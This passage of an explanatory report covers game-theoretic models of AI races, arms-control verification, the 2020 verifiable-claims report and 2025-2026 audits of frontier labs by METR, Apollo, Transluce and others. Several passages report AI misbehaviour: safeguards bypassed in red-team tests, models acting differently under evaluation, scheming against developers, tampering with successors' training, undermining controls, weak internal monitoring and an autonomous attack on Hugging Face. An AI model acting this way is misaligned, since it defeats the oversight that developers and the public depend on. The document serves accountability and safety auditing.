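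*Safety Not Guaranteed* reached the related conclusion that a laggard tends to wait if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. A hostile laggard that is fairly close may gamble, in which case everyone becomes safer if it catches up. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* considered a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the bargain works depends on the size of the gap.

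Two models from 2026 concern how quickly rivals need to observe each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at a steady rate until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the risk is so high that a firm would rather stop than pull further ahead of a rival that had already stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too, so neither goes further. In one of their examples the limit is

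(1/*κ*) ln[(*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀]

Here *β* is how fast better technology raises profits, *γ* is how strongly a firm's market share depends on being ahead, *λ*₀ is the initial risk and *κ* is how fast the risk grows. With *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ*₀ = 0.2, the firms stop at time 1.0 if being ahead has no effect on market share (*γ* = 0). If *γ* = 1, they may go on until time 3.5, when the risk is more than two and a half times as high as at time 1.0. Perfect visibility limits how long the firms race, but they can still take on much more risk before stopping if enough is at stake.

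If one firm stops first and its rival is slow to detect this, the rival may continue for a long time. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. Fast enough detection prevents this, but each firm would then prefer to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that suspect their rival of being the kind that never stops. The race always ended in disaster when trust was low and rarely did when it was high. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection could make the outcome worse because it made waiting for proof a better option than stopping first, but much faster detection helped.

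Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a speed *g*, where a firm's top speed is 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the safe level. The firms can pace themselves to keep to that level, or they can race. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

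If the risk above the safe level is constant, firms that start even can sustain restraint only if that risk is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing can persist as long as the risk is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and either outcome can last at risks between them. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain restraint at much lower risks. But if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the safe level, racing can persist at some levels of danger even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

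A company may also use a new model internally for months before its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay of this kind, together with the threat that a firm that discovers cheating will race from then on. Their formula gives the longest delay at which restraint can survive. With the values above, *g* at 0.5, a constant risk and a discount rate of 3, the results are as follows, treating a unit of time as a year purely for illustration:

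| Risk above the safe level | Longest delay that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | None |
| **0.6** | 1 month |
| **0.75** | 3 months |
| **0.9** | 7 months |
| **1 or more** | Any delay |

The more the firms in this model stand to lose from a disaster, the less closely they need to watch each other. Knowing a rival's capabilities helps here because the firms can respond to each other, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it usually did harm. Restraint in this model means limiting capability, so a firm has to see its rival's capability to know whether the rival is keeping to the limit.

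### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How useful evidence is depends on whether the rivals want to hold back together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's security is its own capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a positive number that measures rivalry. A state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so each state reduces safety work to the minimum. This follows directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that harms both. The justification is that domination by a rival is a more immediate danger than losing control of AI. If leaders see it that way, evidence that a rival has paused will not make them pause.

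*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the same fear of domination but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a state which understood the risks of superintelligence would prefer that nobody built it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and states would race to build it only if the first to have it gained a decisive military advantage. That prospect would give a rival with nuclear weapons reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such a large advantage would also probably require very sudden progress, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. And whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government.

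The paper calls the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be a state's confidence that its rival will hold back. Holding back brings 10*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, a level of confidence that even very poor verification could provide.

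The low threshold, however, depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, a state would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were worth 2.2, more than 83%. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. By the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*, the 10% leaves out the dangers of war and of a takeover at home. Whether imperfect verification is enough thus depends on how dangerous governments believe the race to be.

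*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for a moratorium that serves both countries' own interests. In its model, the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. The smaller *W* is, the less a country gains by giving up safety to win.

### What an inspection gives away

States may be unable to agree on how to check restraint even when both would benefit from it. Arms control would save a great deal of money, and a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in, yet arms control agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections have to reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that they endanger the other.

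In their model, one state might secretly try to build weapons and the other tries to detect it. The first state will keep a deal only if what it stands to lose by cheating outweighs what it stands to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition for a deal without inspections is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, in which case everyone finds out. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict and wasteful arming, and it is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much more the cheater gets from succeeding than from being caught and punished.

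Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 40. The deal then needs a detection probability of at least 22%. If spies and satellites provide only 10%, the deal fails. Inspectors might raise the probability to 50%, which would be enough, but they might also discover where the inspected state's defenses are weak. If the inspecting state then finds an attack more attractive than the deal, it will break the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

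Coe and Vaynman found this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide, in their account, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

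*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this argument but expects the problem to be milder for superintelligence. It draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need less access when they can easily tell the two uses apart, and inspections expose fewer secrets when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and a state could keep them separate from its military's computers. This argument would weaken if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

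According to the paper, control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Competing companies face a similar problem, since a frontier developer trains the models it sells with the same staff, methods and kinds of chips that it would use to break a promise to slow down. An inspector who looked closely enough to confirm the promise might well see trade secrets too. An ideal check would reveal only whether the company had kept its promise.

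## The 2020 report on verifiable claims

In 2020, outsiders had trouble checking whether AI developers kept their promises. More than 80 organizations had published ethics principles for AI, but these were usually too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking them. Haydn Belfield, a project manager at CSER, a Cambridge research center on threats to humanity's survival, told the *Financial Times* that he and his co-authors wanted to know how to tell whether developers were keeping to their principles.

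Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in April 2020. The 59 authors came from 30 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Intel, the RAND Corporation and universities such as Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Montreal. The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier, whose 35 listed participants came from universities, companies and civil society and included Askell, Hadfield and Christiano. Specialists drafted the parts they knew about, and not every author agreed with everything in the report.

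*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was originally meant to cover trust in AI development generally. Reviewers' comments and gaps in the writers' expertise narrowed it to verifiable claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. This left out much that affects whether a developer deserves trust, such as its values, whether it consults the people its systems affect, and what those people can do if it harms them. The report also expresses regret that women made up less than a third of the workshop and that many other groups had little or no voice there.

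### How much of the report concerns rivalry

Brundage and colleagues opened with four questions that different people might ask. A user wants to know whether a translation service keeps sensitive documents private. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic wants to know how to study large AI systems impartially without industry's computing power. Only the fourth comes from a developer, who wants to know whether competitors will cut corners.

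The report also gives three reasons for making claims verifiable. First, people whom AI may harm have a right to scrutinize developers. Second, users, campaigners and policymakers can demand higher standards once they can check whether developers meet them. Third, developers may otherwise race to the bottom. The first two reasons don't depend on competition, so a country with only one AI company would still have reason to adopt most of the proposals.

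*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which updated the work for *Science*, presented it mainly as a way for users and the public to judge developers. It mentioned competitors chiefly to explain why companies keep quiet about their failures, since a company that reports its own may look worse than rivals that don't. It also left out all three hardware proposals. One of these, the precise measurement of computing power, is the part of the 2020 report most directly relevant to whether a rival has secretly trained a large model.

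### Claims, arguments and evidence

Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable one with evidence that bears on how likely it is to be true, even if that evidence does not prove it.

Computer scientists often use "verify" in the stricter sense of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, given certain assumptions. In 2020 these methods did not work for most machine learning, because real models were too large and nobody could specify mathematically what, for example, a vision system should do with every possible image. The methods worked better on the ordinary software around a model. Researchers who analyzed YOLO, a widely used object-recognition program, found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and a flaw that could load wrong but plausible values into the network. A company could fix all of these and still have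 an unsafe model, so for most of the claims that matter, it had to settle for evidence that they were probably true.

The report organizes such evidence with a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which the aviation, nuclear and defense industries use. A claim is a statement about a system, and it may rest on several subclaims. Evidence can come from tests, past experience, formal analysis or the system's design. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this framework, a claim without support counts as an assumption.

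Suppose a company claims that its model, in the version on public sale, gives an untrained person no more help with growing a dangerous virus than a search engine does. This example is invented and is not in the 2020 report, but an engineer might break the claim down like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no such help when people ask directly | Biologists asked 3,000 questions and got no dangerous answer | The questions are a fair sample of what people would ask |
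| People cannot easily get around its refusals | Outside specialists tried for 200 hours and failed | Few attackers have more skill or patience than the specialists |
| Customers get the version that the testers had | The digital fingerprints of the two versions match | Different models would almost never have the same fingerprint |
| Updates do not undo these results | The company repeated the tests after each of its last ten updates | It will go on doing so |

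If the 3,000 questions are a fair sample, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one such question in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer. But a million questions could still produce hundreds of dangerous answers, and a malicious user may ask in a way the biologists didn't think of. Whether the company keeps its promise to continue testing after updates depends on little more than its habits.

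A competitor could accept all four subclaims and still not know whether the company would have delayed the release if the tests had gone badly.

### The ten recommendations

Brundage and colleagues grouped their proposals under institutions, software and hardware:

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions** | Third-party audits | A coalition should set up a task force to study how independent bodies could audit AI systems and who would pay |
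| | Red teaming | Developers should look for flaws in their systems by thinking as attackers would, and share their methods |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try out rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about cases where AI systems behave in harmful or unexpected ways |
| **Software** | Audit trails | Standards bodies should work out what records the makers of safety-critical systems must keep |
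| | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models work, with a focus on assessing risks |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build and share tools that protect data and models, and measure them against common standards |
| **Hardware** | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
| | Compute measurement | At least one developer should account in detail for the computing power that a project uses |
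| | Computing power for academics | Governments should pay for much more of it, so that academics can check industry's claims |

Many of these call for research or a first trial, and none calls for a developer to let a competitor check a particular claim. OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms but did not say which.

### Records, explanations, privacy and computing power

An audit trail is a log of the steps in building, testing and running a system, much like the data recorder on an airliner. A log that the company can edit before an audit is weak evidence, but with a reliable one, an outsider could check whether the company finished its safety tests before deciding to release a model, or whether it used data it had promised not to use. In 2020, the nuclear industry and others already had detailed standards for such records, but AI had none. A year later, Avin and colleagues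 saw early progress, such as guidelines for documenting models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wanted auditors to see records of training, company decisions and how developers allocate computing power. But they found that frontier developers' work was still largely hidden from outsiders, and that even the best audits at the time relied a good deal on what the company chose to provide.

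Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. A vision model might label a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in the background, and an outsider who could see this would know not to trust it with other snowy pictures. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and researchers usually have no independent account of the model's workings to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues therefore warned in 2020 that misleading explanations could create unjustified trust. Many of these methods also require access to a model's internals, and Brundage and colleagues reported in 2026 that most outside assessments still used only public information and publicly available products.

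Privacy-preserving machine learning is a family of techniques for using data or models without exposing them. Differential privacy, for example, protects individuals by adding random noise. In a survey about drug use, each person might toss a coin and answer honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide their answer. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is honest, but about a quarter of answers will be a random "yes", so if 40% of people say yes, the true figure is about 30%. In federated learning, people's data stays on their own devices while the devices jointly train a model.

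A third technique, encrypted computation, is the most useful for checks between rivals. It could let an auditor test a model without seeing inside it, and let the company run the test without seeing the questions. In 2021 few developers knew about privacy-preserving techniques, which lacked standard software. By 2026 some confidential tests were working in practice. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a test whose questions Google cannot see. One of them, William Isaac, had attended the 2019 workshop. The three expected this secrecy to matter most in tests of hacking ability and tests by governments. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using special hardware to protect both the model and the test data, but acknowledges that everyone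 must then trust the hardware's maker.

More computing power would let academics, who have no financial stake in the results, rebuild a company's system, test large models on their own machines and check how much computing power a result really needed. In 2020 companies still published most of their research, so the obstacle for academics was often a lack of computing power. The United States has since created the National AI Research Resource to provide more of it, partly with help from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls Nvidia's contributions generous, but does not count them toward the promise to share information about risks with governments. The 2020 report recommended that governments pay, because companies' support depends on how well their business is doing. By 2026 secrecy was a larger difficulty. Many details of frontier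 models were unpublished, and academics cannot rebuild a model without them, even with plenty of computing power.

### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Brundage and colleagues expected only gradual improvement from their proposals. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but people usually care more about the broad ones. A company can show that its model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a test, but it cannot show in the same way that the model is safe, and competitors often doubt broad claims like that one.

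A claim that others could check may also go unchecked, because customers care more about convenience or because the people who want to check it don't get the chance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. Experts at AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on an OpenAI model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

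Proving that a company's claim is false may not change what the company does, because people harmed by AI often lack the power to make it stop. The authors therefore thought regulation would be necessary. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) recounts a similar argument from a workshop on queer people's views of bounties, that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Competitors have more power than most members of the public, but they may respond to a rival's cheating by taking less care themselves.

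### The appendix on arms control

No higher authority enforces agreements between states to limit weapons. According to Brundage and colleagues, states generally rely on the threat that if one cheats, the others will too. A state that cannot see what the others are doing may assume they are cheating and start building the forbidden weapon too. Early limits on submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air failed in wartime even though many states had wanted restraint. Agreements on blinding lasers and land mines have been more successful, and states have held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

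The authors thought that arms control was more likely to succeed under four conditions:

- Clear lines separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones.
- People's horror at the weapon outweighs its military value.
- States can find out whether others are complying.
- The agreement needs only a few states in order to work.

Military AI meets these conditions poorly. The technology is widely available and has many uses, so states would struggle to agree on what to forbid and to check whether others were complying. The report called a broad ban unlikely to succeed but described bans on particular uses as more promising. Much of the debate concerned weapons that select and kill people without human control. Opponents of a ban often argued that other countries would build these weapons anyway.

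The report also pointed out that hardware is easier to control than the other things that go into AI. People can copy code and models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can do a limited number of calculations per second.

The 2020 report presents its ideas on hardware as exploratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) develops them much further, describing six layers of verification for large-scale AI. It concludes that governments cannot yet be confident in the technical layers, which still need research, trials and deliberate attempts to defeat them.

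### Criticism and second thoughts

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, published two friendly criticisms in 2020. A contributor named Flo hoped that developers and policymakers would try the proposals early and learn from what went wrong, but worried that they might get stuck with the first versions, in which case it could be better to wait.

Rohin Shah, who wrote much of the newsletter, thought that verification was only one way to build trust. He trusts people when he thinks they want what he wants, whether because of their own goals or outside incentives. If researchers found compelling evidence that a certain algorithm would probably cause a catastrophe, developers who all strongly wanted to avoid one could trust each other not to use it. Such evidence would increase what Askell and colleagues called the shared downside, but only if it convinced everyone who could build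 the system.

Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2020 report, later made a sharper criticism with Myers West. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accused AI companies and some safety organizations of replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones. They thought that talk of an arms race had helped these groups justify greater risks, especially in military uses of AI, and they wanted AI in defense to meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. Their criticism exposes a weakness in verifiable claims. If a company chooses both the test and the passing grade, its claim to have passed may be true and easy to check, yet reveal little about whether the system is safe enough.

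Hadfield, another of the 2020 authors, was still calling for independent checks six years later. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) discussed recent hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which the public knew about only because the companies had disclosed them. No independent institution would otherwise have discovered the incidents or required the companies to disclose them.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he, six of his co-authors from 2020 and others argued that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They described four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top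 two levels were not yet feasible.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the case for auditing whole organizations instead of individual models. A rival would learn more of what it wants to know from such an audit, because an auditor who sees how a company makes decisions can check whether it has ever delayed a release to finish its safety work.

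## Outside auditors inside AI companies

A developer can reassure a competitor without showing it private files if both trust an outside auditor who has seen them. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to private information assesses a developer's systems or practices and reports its findings. Developers have good reasons to guard their trade secrets, but Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that this concern can also lead them to evade scrutiny. An auditor can examine the secrets and publish only a conclusion. Audits also reduce a legal problem, since competitors that share research plans with each other may break antitrust law.

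Brundage and colleagues described four forms that auditing could take:

- An independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them.
- Government agencies do all of the auditing themselves.
- One or more private expert organizations do it.
- Each developer audits itself and publishes some of the results.

A competitor has little reason to trust a company's audit of itself, and more reason to trust an audit by a body with legal powers, which can demand documents and doesn't need the company's goodwill to audit it again the next year. Most of the audits of 2025 and 2026 fall between the two, because the auditors are private organizations that the companies invited in.

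Brundage and colleagues mentioned the audited companies, large companies in the industry and taxpayers as possible funders of audits, but left the choice to their proposed task force. Experience with pollution audits suggests that auditors report more honestly when the audited firm neither picks nor pays them. In financial accounting, an auditor's need for a good reputation offsets some of the pressure to please the client. Governments could also license AI auditors, but Brundage and colleagues doubted that one license could cover such a varied field.

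They also suggested a "regulatory market". A government would set the outcome, such as a certain level of safety across the industry, and private regulators would compete to design and carry out the detailed checks. The government would not need to understand every technical method, and the regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better ones. But if developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient, so the government would still have to check whether the regulators were achieving the outcome.

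### What each kind of access can show

The simplest kind of audit is to question a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack into computers. Such tests can support a claim about what a model did on a given set of tasks. That evidence is weaker if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, however much access the tester has.

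Testing only the final version also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, also worries that a model used internally for months before release might tamper with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how closely the company watches it, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

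Auditors can learn more about a model with access to its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it behaves. They can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, to find out what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, can show when an unwanted behavior appeared. The model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, may reveal why it did something. Auditors can use this access to test claims about what a model learned in training.

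In February and March 2026, four competing companies gave the same auditor some of this access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR also said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

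An outside auditor needs access to a company's records to check claims about how it reached a decision. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions and answered follow-up questions with further private evidence. An auditor with such documents can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though it may not know what the company left out.

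In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey's sample was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

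An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They can talk to engineers, look up records that nobody thought to hand over, and notice when practice differs from policy.

| Access | Claims it can support | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Questioning a model** | The model failed at 95 of 100 dangerous tasks | What it does in other situations, and how the company uses it |
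| **Weights, checkpoints and reasoning** | Training did not reward the model for deceiving people | Whether the company acts on warnings |
| **Selected records** | The company's evidence supports its risk estimate | Records that the company did not select |
| **Working inside the company** | The company follows its own safety rules | Anything that managers deliberately conceal |

### METR at Anthropic

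In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access as part of a proposal to slow AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or was commercially sensitive. It expects evaluators to be experts at testing frontier models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

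Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

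METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in August, and it published its first results on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

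METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

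Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. It is debatable whether the redaction right was narrow, given that it removed most of the key evidence. The redactions may have been reasonable, but they kept the evidence from competitors in particular, and an audit needs to convince competitors, among others, if it is to calm a race.

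The same day, METR published a second review, which shows more clearly what private access can add. In its public report in August, Anthropic had described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

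In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Readers who had only the public version of Anthropic's report could not have known how close the estimate was until METR disclosed it, about three months after the report came out.

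A rival could learn how quickly Anthropic is advancing from the figure AP (2026) reported that day, about twice the pace of a year earlier, but could learn little from it about how careful Anthropic is. In some mathematical models of races, knowledge of a competitor's progress makes rivals take more risks. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, which would have given a rival some evidence of Anthropic's care. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

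### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each partner has a different subject and different terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will investigate whether training rewards such behavior and whether demanding tests can provoke it. It will also look for cases that have already occurred inside the company and check whether the model's reasoning would have revealed them.

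METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR may also test the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents, as it did earlier in 2026 with Redwood Research, another safety organization. Bot Mutiny reports that this three-week exercise revealed weaknesses in the monitoring used up to July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

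Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception and similar behavior. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

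Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomed all four partners as credible but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise.

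Other critics agreed with him about the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could discourage the employees who most need to speak to an outsider. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

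### Who controls the audit

The companies still control most of the conditions. OpenAI agreed to the scope of each assessment in advance, and it must approve the people Transluce sends. METR had more freedom at Anthropic but could not stop the company from canceling part of its work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models undermine controls | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are |
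| **Length** | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| **What the company can redact** | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Trade secrets and other non-public information |
| **Other limits** | Anthropic dropped one planned check | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |

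Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment, though Anthropic and OpenAI cover computing costs. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor can still depend on a company in other ways. METR needs access to frontier models to do its work, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It has also received access and free use of models from Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

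Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Customers may not mind, because they never use those models, but a competitor would mind a good deal, since the models are the best guide to what OpenAI will do next. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. This could help correct OpenAI's mistakes even when nobody outside learns of them.

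METR's report on Anthropic appeared a week after the work ended. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI can also request delays. Such delays are sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use, but they are a disadvantage if a competitor is waiting to hear whether a dangerous training run has stopped. Transluce's work will not end before mid-January 2027, so its report will come too late to influence any decision a competitor makes in 2026.

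### How much assurance an audit gives

An audit can mean anything from an afternoon with a model to a permanent office in the company. Brundage and his co-authors at AVERI proposed four assurance levels to make the difference clear. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checking that a dishonest company could not defeat.

At a higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. If a company lists its training runs, an ordinary auditor can check that those runs followed the rules. To rule out deception, the auditor must also establish that the list is complete. That would probably require records that the company cannot alter, an independent measure of how much computing power its chips have used, and freedom to interview any employee without notice. The auditor would also have to stay at the company permanently.

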